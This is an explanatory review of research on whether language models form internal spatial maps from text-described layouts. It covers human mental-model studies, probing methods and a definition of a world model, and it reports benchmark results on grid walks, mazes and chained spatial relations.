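# Do language models build maps from spatial layouts described in text?

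## What would count as a map built from a description?

A large language model is a neural network that learns from a large body of text to predict how a text continues. When given a few sentences about a walk across a grid or the furniture in a room, it will often answer correctly when asked where a turn leads or what stands behind the chair. Researchers disagree about how it does this. The model may build a spatial map as it processes the text, meaning an internal representation that keeps the positions or connections of the layout and that the model uses to answer many different questions about it. Or it may rely on the wording, familiar phrases, and shortcuts that happen to suit the question. A correct answer alone rarely shows which explanation is right.

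The dispute concerns described layouts, which are arrangements of places or objects that the model is given only in words and that have a known correct map. Real geography is a different issue, because a model that puts Paris north of Madrid may have learned that from its training text. It can learn a newly invented layout only from the description.

### An example layout

Here is a small one, first as text:

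> On a square grid, a walker starts at an apple. The walker goes one step east to a bell, one more step east to a cup, one step north to a drum, one step west to an egg, and then one step south. What is there?

The same layout as a graph, that is, a set of points with links between them:

```
          egg ---- drum
           |        |
apple --- bell --- cup
```

And as coordinates, with steps east in the first place and steps north in the second:

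| Move | Position after the move | Object named in the text |
|---|---|---|
| start | (0, 0) | apple |
| east | (1, 0) | bell |
| east | (2, 0) | cup |
| north | (2, 1) | drum |
| west | (1, 1) | egg |
| south | (1, 0) | none |

The answer is the bell. The graph records only which objects are connected. The bell and the drum are two links apart, through either the cup or the egg. Coordinates add direction and straight-line distance. A system that had the graph but not the coordinates would still answer many questions.

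In a synthetic layout, a program sets the coordinates first and writes the text from them, so the right answer to any question can be calculated. *SpatialText* (Jiang, Qin and Li, 2026), a benchmark of spatial questions posed purely in text, includes 80 scenes generated this way. The program computes every "left of" or "above" from the coordinates, so a wrong answer points to the model's reasoning rather than to an annotation error. In half of these scenes, the program deliberately withholds some relations, and the right response to certain questions is that the answer can't be determined from the text. The choice of objects also matters, because beds tend to stand against walls and a model may guess as much without mapping the room. *Evaluating Spatial Understanding of Large Language Models* (Yamada, Bao and colleagues, 2023) uses grids filled with randomly chosen objects, such as a box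 turtle and a table lamp, whose positions can't be guessed from how they usually appear in text.

Two kinds of question are common in this field. A path query asks where a sequence of moves ends, or which moves lead from one place to another. "How does one get from the apple to the egg?" is a path query, and the short answer (east, then north) is a route the walker never took. A relation query asks where one place is relative to another, such as where the drum is relative to the apple. The answer is two steps east and one step north, though no sentence mentions both objects.

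To answer the question at the end of the walk, a reader can keep a running total of the moves. The name for this, borrowed from the study of animal navigation, is path integration:

(1, 0) + (1, 0) + (0, 1) + (−1, 0) + (0, −1) = (1, 0)

The total gives a position but no object. The reader must also notice that the walk has been at (1, 0) before, and that a bell was there. Loop closure is recognising a return to an earlier place when the text does not mention the return. It requires some record of where things were as well as the walker's current position.

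The text above uses an allocentric frame, which gives positions relative to fixed directions such as north. An egocentric frame gives them relative to an observer's body and heading. If the walker starts facing east, the egocentric version is "go ahead to the bell, go ahead to the cup, turn left and go ahead to the drum, turn left and go ahead to the egg, turn left and go ahead." "Left" means north the first time, west the second and south the third, so the reader has to track heading as well as position. In *Perspective in spatial descriptions*, the psychologists Taylor and Tversky report that theorists of spatial language make a finer distinction, between frames centred on a viewer, on an object and on the environment. Jiang and colleagues classify "to the left of the bed" as egocentric even when the bed's orientation, rather than an observer's, determines which side is left.

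### Maps in rats and in readers

Saying that something "has a map" can be shorthand for flexible behaviour, or it can be a claim about what is inside. This ambiguity predates language models. In *Cognitive Maps in Rats and Men* (1948), the psychologist Edward Tolman held that a rat in a maze does more than connect stimuli with responses. Its brain turns incoming signals into a tentative map of routes and surroundings, and the map determines what the rat does. Textbooks usually treat this as the first proposal that animals carry internal maps. The philosopher Delmore disagrees in *Re-Charting Tolman's Cognitive Maps* (2024), reading the map as a metaphor, and sometimes an actual diagram, for causes of behaviour that psychologists could model. On this reading, the notion of a map-like thing in the head took hold only in the 1970s. John O'Keefe and Lynn Nadel, who did most to establish that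 later notion, also distinguished Tolman's maps from the ones they proposed to find in the brain.

With human readers, it is hard to separate memory for the text from a model of the scene. Johnson-Laird (1985), in *Logical thinking*, distinguished a superficial representation, close to the wording, from a mental model of the state of affairs. The evidence came largely from a 1982 experiment by Mani and Johnson-Laird, which Payne (1993) describes in detail in *Memory for mental models of spatial descriptions*. Subjects read four sentences describing the layout of five objects, then judged whether a diagram matched. One text placed a bookshelf to the left of a chair, a table to the right of the chair, a sideboard in front of the bookshelf, and a bed in front of the chair. This description is determinate because only one arrangement fits it. If the text instead placed the table to the right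 of the *bookshelf*, the description would be indeterminate, because the table could be on either side of the chair.

Subjects then took a surprise memory test, in which they ranked four descriptions by how closely they resembled what they had read: the original, a reworded description of the same arrangement, and two descriptions of other arrangements. Ranking the original and the reworded version above the other two counted as memory for gist, and ranking the original above the reworded version counted as verbatim memory. Gist memory was better for determinate texts (88% against 58%), and verbatim memory was better for indeterminate ones (88% against 68%). Mani and Johnson-Laird concluded that readers build a model when the text permits one and remember it rather than the wording, but remember the sentences when the text leaves the arrangement open.

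Payne could not reproduce this result in three attempts. The first used stricter materials and the second returned to the original method, but determinacy did not reliably affect either kind of memory in either experiment. Payne did not deny that people construct mental models. He suggested that they remember a trace of the construction, namely which two objects they placed first and which earlier object they connected each later one to. In the second experiment, gist memory did depend on how much the construction steps for the two equivalent descriptions overlapped, and in the third, changing the order of the sentences hurt performance. Indeterminacy still causes readers difficulty while they reason. *Dealing with indeterminacy in spatial descriptions* (2008) reports that people told only that B and C are both to the left of A tend to represent one of the possible orders and ignore the other.

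Better evidence for a model of the scene comes from Taylor and Tversky's *Spatial Mental Models Derived from Survey and Route Descriptions* (1992). They invented four environments (a resort area, a town, a zoo and a convention centre) and wrote two descriptions of each. The survey version described the place from above in compass terms, while the route version led "you" through it using left and right. In the first experiment, each student read two texts of each kind, judged 28 statements about each environment true or false, and drew a map from memory. Some statements came straight from the text, and others had to be inferred from it. The inferences were written in both styles, so readers of a route text also had to judge compass relations.

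Readers were faster on sentences they had seen than on inferences, which suggests that they checked the sentences they had seen against a memory of the text. Route readers judged inferences with compass directions as quickly and accurately as survey readers did, and survey readers did as well as route readers on inferences from the route perspective. Their maps were good, with 1.31 errors out of a possible 12.5 after route texts and 0.68 after survey texts. Taylor and Tversky concluded that both groups had built much the same model, tied to neither perspective. They compared it to an architect's model of a town, which one can view from any side.

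The conclusion rests on finding no difference, which always calls for caution. But the finding held in four experiments, including one in which readers saw a single text and weren't told they would have to draw a map. The same measures were also sensitive enough to detect a difference between verbatim statements and inferences. The finding applies to coarse spatial relations in clear, well-organised texts, not to exact distances. Readers also tended to draw landmarks in the order the text introduced them, which fits Payne's idea that the way readers construct a mental map leaves a trace in memory.

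The design transfers quite well to language models. A researcher can describe a layout in one frame, then ask about unstated relations in the other. The memory measures do not transfer well, because a model normally has the description available while it answers. Researchers can, however, examine the model's internals instead.

### Reading a network's internal states

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that has thousands of entries in a large model. A series of layers then revises each token's vector, drawing on the vectors of the tokens before it. The vector for one token at one layer is called a hidden state. In early layers, the hidden state for "egg" reflects little more than the word itself. In later layers, it can also reflect the preceding text, such as the fact that the walker went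 west from the drum to reach the egg, and possibly the egg's position at (1, 1).

A linear probe tests for that possibility. It is a simple function that a researcher fits from outside, and for the east–west coordinate it has the form

x̂ = w · h + b

where h is the hidden state, w a list of weights and b a constant. The researcher collects hidden states from many layouts whose coordinates are known, chooses the w and b that give the smallest squared errors, and then tries the probe on layouts that played no part in the fitting. A second probe does the same for north–south. If the predictions are good, the coordinate is decodable.

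The usual score is R², the share of the variation in the true values that the predictions account for:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared deviations of the true values from their mean)

In the example, the true east–west values from apple to egg are 0, 1, 2, 2 and 1. Their mean is 1.2, and their squared deviations from it add up to 2.8. If a probe predicts 0.2, 1.1, 1.7, 1.9 and 1.1, its squared errors add up to 0.16, so R² is 1 − 0.16/2.8, or about 0.94. A probe that always predicted the mean would score 0, and a bad probe can score below 0 on new layouts.

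A high R² shows that a simple function can read the information from the network's internal activity, but not that the network uses it. Testing that requires a causal intervention, in which the researcher changes or removes part of the activity and checks whether the answers change. Suppose the probe finds the walker at (1, 1) after the egg, and the researcher alters the hidden states so that the probe now gives (0, 1). The apple is one step south of (0, 1). If the model now answers "apple" for a step south where it used to answer "bell", the stored position contributed to the answer. Removal is harder to interpret, because it may cause the model to fail for reasons that have nothing to do with space.

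### A definition of a world model

Arguments over whether networks contain "world models" often founder on the phrase, and Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, try to pin it down. Let W be the world, here the grid with its five objects. An observation function α turns the world into an input, here the description. The network turns the input into an output, and one can cut it in two at some layer: f₁ carries the input to the hidden states Z, and f₂ carries Z to the answer. Z contains a world model M if there are two simple functions, φ₁ from the world to M and g from the hidden states to M, such that

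φ₁ = g ∘ f₁ ∘ α

This means that reading the coordinates directly off the grid gives the same result as writing the description, running the network on it up to the chosen layer, and applying the probe g. In practice the match need only be approximate. The functions must be simple, because a sufficiently complex g could compute the map itself even if the network had not built one.

Several further conditions rule out trivial cases. A world model is *learned* only if no equally simple function could extract it from the input directly. The walker's final east–west position, for example, is the number of times "east" occurs minus the number of times "west" occurs. This is a linear function of word counts, so a probe that recovers it may have found only a tally. The egg's position is harder to extract, because one must tie a running total to a particular name. The model is *emergent* if it cannot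 be read just as simply from the output; a network whose task is to print coordinates almost has to represent them. It is *causal* if it helps determine part of the output, and *local* if all this holds only for some inputs, which is the most that Li and colleagues expect of a general-purpose system.

The definition does not require accuracy or the ability to simulate the results of actions. In Li and colleagues' view, a program that looks up every tic-tac-toe position in a table has no model of the game, even though it would predict the board perfectly. A network that represents where things are could satisfy the definition and still be unable to plan a route, so an internal spatial map that can be used to answer many kinds of question is a stronger requirement.

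### What philosophers dispute

If a probe recovers coordinates from a model, the model may still not use that information. *Use and usability* (2026), a survey of how several disciplines talk about representation, treats linear decodability as a sign that information is in a usable format, assuming that later stages of the system can read linear codes too. *Map Users and Mapmakers* (Wu, 2026) separates three findings that are often grouped under the word "map": a researcher can recover locations from a system's activity, the system itself uses them to tell locations apart, and it infers routes from the relations between them. Whether the first finding is enough for representation depends on one's theory of content. Some theories make a state's role in inference part of what it represents, while others look to how the state came to be selected for its use. Wu doesn't choose between these theories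 and asks what each finding justifies claiming.

A system that uses a map correctly may still be unable to build one from a description. Wu imagines two systems with the same correct map of six locations and the same search procedure, so they agree on every connection and every shortest route. Both then receive reports about a new set of passages among the six locations. One records a new map, while the other keeps reasoning correctly about the old one. No number of questions about the original passages would have revealed this difference.

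The point applies to Othello-GPT, a network that learned from transcripts of the board game Othello and came to represent the state of the board. When researchers altered that representation, the network predicted different moves. According to Wu, this shows that the network uses a board model it acquired in training, but leaves open whether the trained network could work out a different game from examples. Described layouts require a model to make a map, because each new description needs a new one. Descriptions still differ in how much of the map they leave the reader to make. A list of coordinates gives the finished map, while a record of a walk gives observations from which the reader must assemble it.

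### Four grades of evidence

Correct answers are the easiest evidence to collect. A researcher can ask the model where the walk ends in many new layouts and compare its score with chance, which is one in five if the model has five named objects to choose from. A good score shows that the model somehow extracts the information needed to answer this question.

Answers that stay consistent across questions and wordings are harder to produce by accident. A model that puts the bell south of the egg should also put the egg north of the bell, find the two-step route from apple to egg, and give the same answers when the description uses left turns instead of compass directions. Its mistakes should be consistent too, so if it has misplaced the drum, its answers about the drum should all be wrong in the same direction. Taylor and Tversky's case for maps in human readers rests on this kind of evidence.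 Inconsistency is weaker evidence against a map than it seems, because a model could have a sound allocentric map but convert it poorly to left and right. Such a model would show the pattern that Jiang and colleagues found, with strong results on compass relations and weak results on egocentric ones, from which they inferred that the models rely on word associations and build no coherent internal representation.

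Another kind of evidence is that a probe can decode positions from the model's internal states, which can happen even when the model answers badly. This evidence is stronger if the probe works on unfamiliar layouts, does worse on the input alone, and fails on the states of a randomly constructed network. Even then, the decoded positions may have no effect on the model's answers in the task.

The most direct evidence of a map is that changing an object's position inside the model changes the model's answers to match. Suppose a researcher moves the egg from (1, 1) to (0, 1). A step south from the egg should now end at the apple, the route from the apple to the egg should shrink to a single step north, and the egg should lie two steps west of the drum. If the model has a map, all three answers should change. If only the first changes, the researcher has found something that affects just that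 one question.

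## How well do models follow described walks on grids, rings and trees?

In a 2023 test by Yamada and colleagues, a program takes a random walk through one of their layouts of random objects and describes it in text. The text names the object at each new place, but not the one reached by the last move, which returns to a place already visited (loop closure). The model has to name that object. In the smallest square version, the walker starts at the bottom-left corner beside a box turtle, goes right to a table lamp, up to an American black bear, left to a hand plane, and then down, so the correct answer is the box turtle.

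The test works on any structure with loops. On triangular and hexagonal grids, the walker follows the edges of the tiles, so the moves include "up-right" and "down-left". On a ring, one instruction can carry the walker past several places at once. For example, on a ring of four dots with a palace at the top, the walker might go one dot clockwise to a gong, two more to a shopping basket, and then another two. The walker has then moved five dots, one more than a full lap, and is back at the gong. A solver can find this answer by adding up the moves and taking the remainder after division by four, so the ring tests arithmetic at least as much as spatial reasoning.

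The main comparison used walks of eight moves on a square grid of nine places, a ring of twelve, a triangular grid with three rows of tiles and a hexagonal grid with three tiles. Yamada and colleagues gave the models no worked examples, told them to answer without explanation, and counted only exact matches as correct.

The baseline is one in eight, the success rate of picking at random among the eight objects on the path. Using the map's geometry allows better guesses. On a square grid coloured like a chessboard, every move changes the colour under the walker, so after eight moves only the first, third, fifth or seventh object can be right. On the hexagonal map, the only loop short enough for an eight-move walk goes around a single tile and takes six moves, so the answer is always the third object unless the last move retraces the one before it. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time,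 scored below chance on hexagons, often because it named the first object on the path.

| Structure | GPT-4 | People |
|---|---|---|
| Square, 9 places | 0.69 | 0.90 |
| Ring, 12 places | 0.22 | 0.78 |
| Triangular grid | 0.20 | 0.58 |
| Hexagonal grid | 0.05 | 0.41 |

The older GPT-3.5 scored below chance on all four structures. Llama 2 70B and CodeLlama 34B, two open models from Meta, mostly did worse than GPT-4, but the same structures were hard for them. The smallest Llama models scored close to zero.

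The human figures come from 18 people who gave 180 answers, between 41 and 48 for each structure. That is enough to show that people outperform GPT-4, but the difference between their accuracy on triangles and hexagons remains uncertain. Yamada and colleagues excluded five more people for failing more than one of four check questions. Those questions were easy versions of the same task, so this removed some people who were just bad at it. With only one participant excluded, human accuracy falls to 0.48 on triangles and 0.36 on hexagons, still far above GPT-4. A more serious problem is that people had half an hour for 14 questions and could work through each one, while GPT-4 had to answer immediately.

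### What made a walk hard for GPT-4

To separate the length of the walk from the shape of the map, Yamada and colleagues collected 6,100 GPT-4 answers and fitted a logistic regression. This predicts the odds of a correct answer, meaning the probability p of being right divided by the probability of being wrong:

log(p / (1 − p)) = 3.448 − 0.345 × steps − 0.002 × edges − penalty

"Steps" is the number of moves in the text, and "edges" is the number of links in the whole map. The penalty is 0 for a square grid, 1.820 for a triangular grid, 2.117 for a ring and 2.327 for a hexagonal grid.

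Each extra step multiplies the odds of a correct answer by e^−0.345, or about 0.71. If GPT-4 is right two times in three, one more step lowers its accuracy to about 59%. The structure has an equally clear effect. Switching from a square to a hexagonal grid lowers the odds as much as adding nearly seven steps (2.327/0.345). The number of edges has no reliable effect, which makes sense because the text describes only the places on the walk, not the rest of the map.

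The square grid in the main comparison has 12 edges and the hexagonal one 15, so for eight steps the regression gives:

square: 3.448 − 2.760 − 0.024 = 0.664, so p = 1/(1 + e^−0.664) ≈ 0.66

hexagon: 3.448 − 2.760 − 0.030 − 2.327 = −1.669, so p = 1/(1 + e^1.669) ≈ 0.16

The prediction for squares is close to GPT-4's score of 0.69, and the same calculation also comes within a few points for rings and triangles. For hexagons, the regression predicts three times the actual accuracy. It assumes that an extra step has the same effect on every structure, but an extra step may hurt accuracy more on hexagons.

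GPT-4's decline on longer walks doesn't show whether it had a map. Any process that updates a position move by move and sometimes makes a mistake will do worse on longer walks, whether it fills in a map or only keeps a tally of the moves.

### Why squares were easy

Yamada and colleagues attributed the advantage of squares to familiarity. Training text has many tables, cities laid out in blocks, and programming exercises about square mazes, while triangular and hexagonal grids are rare. They tested this by rotating the square grid 45 degrees. GPT-4 scored 0.66 on the rotated grid and 0.71 on the upright one, and they concluded that the two-axis structure itself explained its strong performance.

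The check rules out a narrow version of the familiarity account, in which GPT-4 just had practice with the words "up" and "right". Square grids may still be easier to put into coordinates. On a triangular grid, the obvious coordinates can give the wrong position. Suppose a solver counts "right" as one column and each diagonal move as one column and one row. A walker starts at (0, 0), goes right to a hand plane, then goes up-right, down-right and left, which leads back to the hand plane. The solver puts the hand plane at (1, 0) but the walker at (2, 0), where it has recorded no object. The two positions match only if the solver counts "right" and "left" as two columns each.

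But this can't be the whole explanation either, because GPT-4 did worst on the hexagonal grid, where tracking position in the obvious way is enough to recognize every return to an earlier location.

### Trees and the size of a map

Because a tree has no loops, Yamada and colleagues used a different question for trees. The text lists nine objects and the "children" of each, then asks about a relationship four links long. In one example, the moped's parent is the garter snake, whose parent is the great white shark. The shark's other child is the Gila monster, which has two children, a Christmas stocking and a horse-drawn vehicle. These two are the moped's cousins, and the model must name both to be marked correct.

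GPT-4 answered 51% of the tree questions correctly. For a fair comparison, Yamada and colleagues also described a nine-place square and a nine-place ring in full and asked about four moves on each. GPT-4 did better on the square than on the tree, and worse on the ring. GPT-3.5 and the Llama models did better on the tree than on the square, so GPT-4 stood out on the square. Family relationships are common in ordinary text, which may have helped the weaker models on the tree. The tree has no directions or distances, so success on it shows at most that a model can follow links.

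Another task asked for the size of a rectangle after a walk that visited every place in it. One can solve it by tracking the smallest and largest coordinates reached:

width = largest x − smallest x + 1

and likewise for height. GPT-4 gave the right dimensions for 61.2% of rectangles measuring 3 by 4, but only 10.3% of those measuring 2 by 6, which have the same number of places. With 24 places, its accuracy was 16.2% for 4 by 6, 1.6% for 3 by 8, and 0.5% for 2 by 12.

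This looks more like guessing than measuring. A system could produce the same ordering by counting the places and naming the squarest rectangle with that many, without working out how far the walk extended. The rectangle's orientation also mattered. GPT-4 did better on 4 by 3 than on 3 by 4 when the text named objects, but worse when it gave only directions. If GPT-4 had been using an internal map to find the size, orientation should have made little difference.

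### Writing and drawing before answering

All these scores depend on GPT-4 having to answer immediately. Yamada and colleagues also let weaker models work the problem out first. GPT-3.5 improved when shown examples with a chain of thought (intermediate reasoning written out before the answer), but the gain levelled off after three to five examples. CodeLlama 34B did no better when it wrote a program to track the walk (0.20, against 0.25 without one), because the programs often took wrong turns.

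Menon, Zemel and Vondrick (2024), in *Whiteboard-of-Thought*, ran the same kinds of walk on GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model that also accepts images. They compared direct answers and written reasoning with a third method, in which the model writes a short plotting program, a computer runs it, and the resulting picture goes back to the model to read the answer from. The scores are percentages:

| Structure | Direct answer | Written reasoning | Drawing |
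|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 68 | 98 | 50 |
| Square turned 45 degrees | 63 | 51 | 52 |
| Ring | 14 | 25 | 41 |
| Triangular grid | 16 | 26 | 55 |
| Hexagonal grid | 3 | 8 | 61 |

Written reasoning brought scores close to perfect on the upright square grid but barely helped on hexagonal grids. It lowered scores on the rotated square grid, even though the two square grids have exactly the same connections. Rotating the grid lowered GPT-4o's score by five points when it answered directly and by 47 when it reasoned in writing. This weakens the conclusion Yamada and colleagues drew from their rotation check. Written reasoning seems to have relied on moves that change one coordinate at a time, so having two axes was not enough.

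Drawing had the opposite effect, raising accuracy on hexagons from 8% to 61% and lowering it on the upright square to 50%. The plotting program does the geometry, so the model can see a return to an earlier place instead of calculating it. But the model still has to write the program correctly and read the picture, and it can fail at either step even on an easy grid. The benefit also depends on the task. In *MindCube* (2025), where the questions are about photographs of a scene, having a model plot its map as an image instead of writing it as text raised accuracy only from 41.33% to 43.13%.

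None of this is good evidence for a map inside the model. A model that writes "(1, 0)" after every move, or draws the walk, has a map in its own output. Producing that map from the description is still an achievement, but the model need not hold the whole layout in its hidden states while it answers.

### Walks in which the walker turns

By March 2026, the best models could do far more than GPT-4. *Grid Spatial Understanding* (Sidhu and Hockenmaier, 2026) tested models on three kinds of text-only problem: following or giving directions on a grid, saying where an object is, and recognising the shape formed by a list of coloured blocks.

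The directions come in two versions. In the fixed (allocentric) version, "right 2, forward 1" from (0, 0) ends at (2, 1). In the body-relative (egocentric) version, the walker turns to face each direction before moving, so forward after a right turn means further right, and the same instructions end at (3, 0). Each walk has one to four legs, and the prompt gives one worked example first.

The smaller models had trouble with turns. Llama 8B reached the correct endpoint in 99% of flat walks with fixed directions, so its arithmetic was evidently sound, but in only 33% of those with body-relative directions. Sidhu and Hockenmaier read the written reasoning and found that models often worked out the new heading correctly and then moved as if they still faced the original way. Longer walks were harder. GPT-4o scored 100% on body-relative walks with one leg, 72% with two, 68% with three and 44%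 with four.

The table gives results for some of the models, as percentages. The first two columns count fully correct answers. The other columns give partial credit based on how much the terms in the answer overlap with those in the correct one.

| Model | Follow body-relative directions | Give body-relative directions | Place an object relative to the viewer | Name the shapes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
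| Llama 8B | 33 | 6 | 46 | 23 |
| Qwen 72B | 49 | 47 | 80 | 43 |
| GPT-4o | 71 | 67 | 96 | 53 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100 | 100 | 100 | 87 |
| Llama 8B after training | 82 | 61 | 87 | 93 |

Shapes were difficult because the model had to work out what a list of up to 199 blocks formed together, such as a cube or a row that is half orange and half blue. Smaller models tended to give vague answers ("structure", "platform") or name a flat shape instead of a solid one, such as a square instead of a cube.

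Google's Gemini 3 Pro made no errors on any of the walks. It also solved harder ones that Sidhu and Hockenmaier tried later, with arbitrarily many legs, fractional distances and turns at odd angles. It struggled only with a problem that combined three tasks: following body-relative directions, picking two block structures out of a jumbled list, and saying where one lay relative to the other as seen from its final position. Its overlap score on that problem fell to 62%.

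The last row of the table shows Llama 8B after Sidhu and Hockenmaier trained it on 3,000 practice problems for each task, adjusting only a small set of added weights. The problems for the walks and object locations included written-out reasoning. The trained model overtook GPT-4o at following directions but got worse at giving directions in the fixed version, falling from 69% to 57%. The result shows that a small model can learn the procedure, but because the practice and test problems came from the same generator, it doesn't show that the model could handle another kind of layout.

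These walks also require less of the model than those of Yamada and colleagues. They have no objects along the way, so the model never has to recognise a place it has already visited. It only has to add up moves correctly as its heading changes, and it can write down every intermediate position.

Length is no longer much of an obstacle to tracking positions either. *SnorkelSpatial*, a benchmark from the data company Snorkel AI, describes pieces on a square board and then lists between 10 and 200 actions that move or turn the pieces or the board, which carries the pieces with it. GPT-5.4 answered 99% of the 330 problems correctly, GPT-5 74%, and GPT-4.1 15%. The regression fitted to GPT-4 would put the chance of a correct answer after 200 steps at practically zero. The tasks differ too much for a strict comparison, but the steep decline with length was clearly a limit of the 2023 model and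 the way it had to answer, not of language models in general.

### Finding a route

Older models were much worse at path queries that ask for a route. In *Lost in Aggregation*, Jiang, Luo and Meng (2026) gave GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 70B mazes from 3 by 3 to 30 by 30 cells. The mazes have no loops, so each is a tree laid out on a grid, with exactly one route from start to goal. The models were given a list of open cells and had to write out the whole path.

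All three models almost always failed once the mazes reached 10 by 10. Yet when Jiang, Luo and Meng asked the same models single questions about much larger mazes, such as which neighbouring cells were open or which way the goal lay, the models answered 30% to 75% correctly. In failed attempts, the first mistake was usually taking a wrong branch at a junction (59%) or misreading nearby cells (39%), and rarely choosing the wrong overall direction. Jiang, Luo and Meng conclude that the models have the separate skills but fail to combine them over a long plan.

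A simpler explanation is that ordinary mistakes add up over a long route, which would be enough to produce the collapse. Guessing gets 25% on most of the single questions and 50% on one type, so a score of 30% may reflect very little skill. Even a model that picks the right branch three times in four will get through ten junctions without error only about 6% of the time (0.75^10).

When a simple algorithm walked the corridors and consulted GPT-4o only at junctions, the model's success rate rose by as much as 92 percentage points on medium-sized mazes. The rate fell again once the mazes reached 30 by 30.

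Written reasoning helps with route-finding too. *Mind the Gap Between Spatial Reasoning and Acting!* (2026) tested models on path puzzles on flat grids, and those that reasoned at length were three to five times as accurate as those that didn't. Giving models an image of the puzzle cut the solve rate by 73%, and Jiang, Luo and Meng found coordinates in text far more useful than pictures of the maze. Both results fit the drop that Menon and colleagues saw when GPT-4o drew upright squares. Text already supplies convenient coordinates on a square grid, so adding a picture mostly gives the model more chances to misread the layout.

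### Beyond square grids

There seem to be no published scores for the models of late 2026 on walks on triangular or hexagonal grids, the structures that gave GPT-4 the most trouble. *BIG-Bench Extra Hard*, a set of 23 difficult reasoning tasks, includes spatial reasoning, but the LLM Stats ranking for it gives only an average over the whole set.

Indirect evidence suggests that these walks are no longer hard for a model that can reason in writing. Gemini 3 Pro handled turns at odd angles, which is most of what a hexagonal grid adds to the arithmetic. In SnorkelSpatial, a piece that leaves one side of the board reappears on the other, so tracking it takes the same remainder arithmetic as a ring. It would be surprising if a model that can do this through 200 actions failed at an eight-move walk on a hexagonal grid. It is harder to guess how well the model would do if it had to answer immediately,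 as GPT-4 did.

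## How well do models combine stated relations, room layouts and compass directions?

A described walk gives its moves in order from a known starting point. A description of a scene usually gives relations between pairs of objects instead, in whatever order the writer chose. To answer a relation query, a reader may first have to find the right sentences and put them in order:

> The hat is above and to the right of the globe. The jar is below the iron. The globe is above the fan. The iron is to the left of the hat. Where is the jar relative to the fan?

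Suppose that each relation covers exactly one square of a grid, and that "above" means directly above. Each sentence is then a vector, with steps to the right in the first place and steps up in the second. Sorting the sentences into a chain from the fan to the jar gives:

| Link | Vector |
|---|---|
| fan to globe | (0, 1) |
| globe to hat | (1, 1) |
| hat to iron | (−1, 0) |
| iron to jar | (0, −1) |

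The position of the jar relative to the fan is the sum:

(0, 1) + (1, 1) + (−1, 0) + (0, −1) = (0, 1)

The answer is "above", the direction of this sum. Only the signs of the coordinates matter, so (3, 1) and (1, 2) both count as "above and to the right". The globe is also at (0, 1), so it shares a square with the jar. A reader who only added up the chain would miss this, just as someone who only tracks a walk misses the return to an earlier place.

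Everyday language gives no distances, though. If the steps have unknown lengths a, b, c, d and e, the sum becomes

(0, a) + (b, c) + (−d, 0) + (0, −e) = (b − d, a + c − e)

Either part can be positive, zero or negative, so the jar could be anywhere relative to the fan. The four sentences give a definite answer only if the objects are on a grid and each step is one unit.

A simpler case has only two layouts. Three things stand in a row, and the text says that the piano is to the right of the stool and also to the right of the rug:

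```
stool    rug      piano
rug      stool    piano
```

The text doesn't determine where the stool is relative to the rug, so the correct answer is that its position is unknown. A benchmark can also ask whether the stool could be on the left, which is true, or whether it must be, which is false. Or it can accept any answer that fits some layout consistent with the text, in which case "left" and "right" both pass and "above" fails. These conventions reward different things, so a score is hard to interpret without knowing which one the benchmark uses.

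### Chains of relations

*StepGame* (Shi, Zhang and Lipani, 2022) avoids the problem by making every relation one grid square long, so each question has exactly one answer. Each story states one to ten relations, in shuffled order, among objects named by letters, and the question asks how two of the objects are related. The nine possible answers are the eight directions and "overlap". To vary the wording, Shi and colleagues had online workers describe pictures of two objects, which produced sentences such as "J is at O's 6 o'clock". A harder version adds distractors. Some branch off the chain of relations that links the two objects in the question, some form a separate chain, and some open a second route between the two objects.

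An older benchmark, bAbI, contains similar questions, and specialised neural networks answered nearly all of them correctly. But when Shi and colleagues reduced its route-finding problems to the sentences needed to answer them, 80.2% of the test problems also appeared in the training data. Their network scored above 99% on bAbI's spatial questions. On StepGame, it scored 86% with one relation, 31% with five and 21% with ten, while guessing would score 11%. It was trained only on stories with up to five relations and no distractors.

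StepGame's labels overstate the number of reasoning steps its questions require. A "ten-hop" story links eleven objects in a chain, but the program that generates the questions picks two of those objects at random, and they are on average only four links apart. The story therefore partly tests whether a model can ignore irrelevant sentences.

Some of StepGame's answers were also wrong. Li, Hogg and Cohn (2024), in *Advancing Spatial Reasoning in Large Language Models*, found mistakes in 14 of the 214 sentence templates. One template for "A is below B" put B at the bottom of A. The answers were based on the intended relations, so a model that read a faulty sentence correctly could be marked wrong. Without distractors, 8% of stories with one relation and 54% of those with ten contained a faulty sentence. With distractors, the figures were 20% and 74%. A faulty sentence matters only if the answer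 depends on it, but the errors still made long stories look harder than they were. They probably lowered the scores of general language models most, since a network trained on StepGame could learn the intended meaning of many faulty sentences.

Li and colleagues corrected the templates where they could, removed the rest and tested again. With five worked examples in the prompt, GPT-4 got all the one-relation questions right but only 25% of those with ten relations. The ten-relation score rose to 65% when they had GPT-4 write out each step, in which it found a sentence about the current object, restated it simply and added its vector to a running total. It rose to 95% when GPT-4 first assembled the chain of relations, keeping several partial chains open in case one could not be completed, and added the vectors afterwards.

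GPT-4 therefore had trouble finding the right sentences in the right order, but it added the vectors easily. Each GPT-4 score comes from only 20 questions, but a rise from 25% to 95% is too large to be luck. Ordinary software can also add the vectors. When the older GPT-3 only translated sentences into relations and a logic program worked out the answers, the combination made two mistakes in 1,000 questions.

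The latest detailed scores come from *Spatial Reasoning via Modality Switching Between Language and Symbolic Representations* (2026), which tested OpenAI's GPT-5.1 on 125 questions for each length. The table puts them beside the earlier results, as percentages:

| Relations in the story | Shi and colleagues' network | GPT-4, worked examples only | GPT-4, chain first | GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
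| 1 | 86 | 100 | not tested | 99 |
| 3 | 50 | 55 | 85 | 85 |
| 5 | 31 | 40 | 90 | 79 |
| 8 | 24 | 35 | 90 | 61 |
| 10 | 21 | 25 | 95 | 58 |

The columns aren't strictly comparable, because GPT-4 faced no distractors. If any faulty templates survived in the later test set, they would also have lowered GPT-5.1's scores most on the longest stories. Still, the decline is surprising because the slightly newer GPT-5.4 followed up to 200 actions almost without error in SnorkelSpatial. One difference is that SnorkelSpatial presents its actions in order, whereas StepGame shuffles its sentences. Llama 3.1 70B, an open model in the same 2026 study, gained most from a grid that left out irrelevant objects, which also suggests that much of the difficulty is in finding the relevant information.

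Other models do far worse than GPT-5.1. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) reports that a model trained on images and text scored 32.4% with five relations and 19.2% with nine. There seem to be no published StepGame scores for the strongest models of late 2026.

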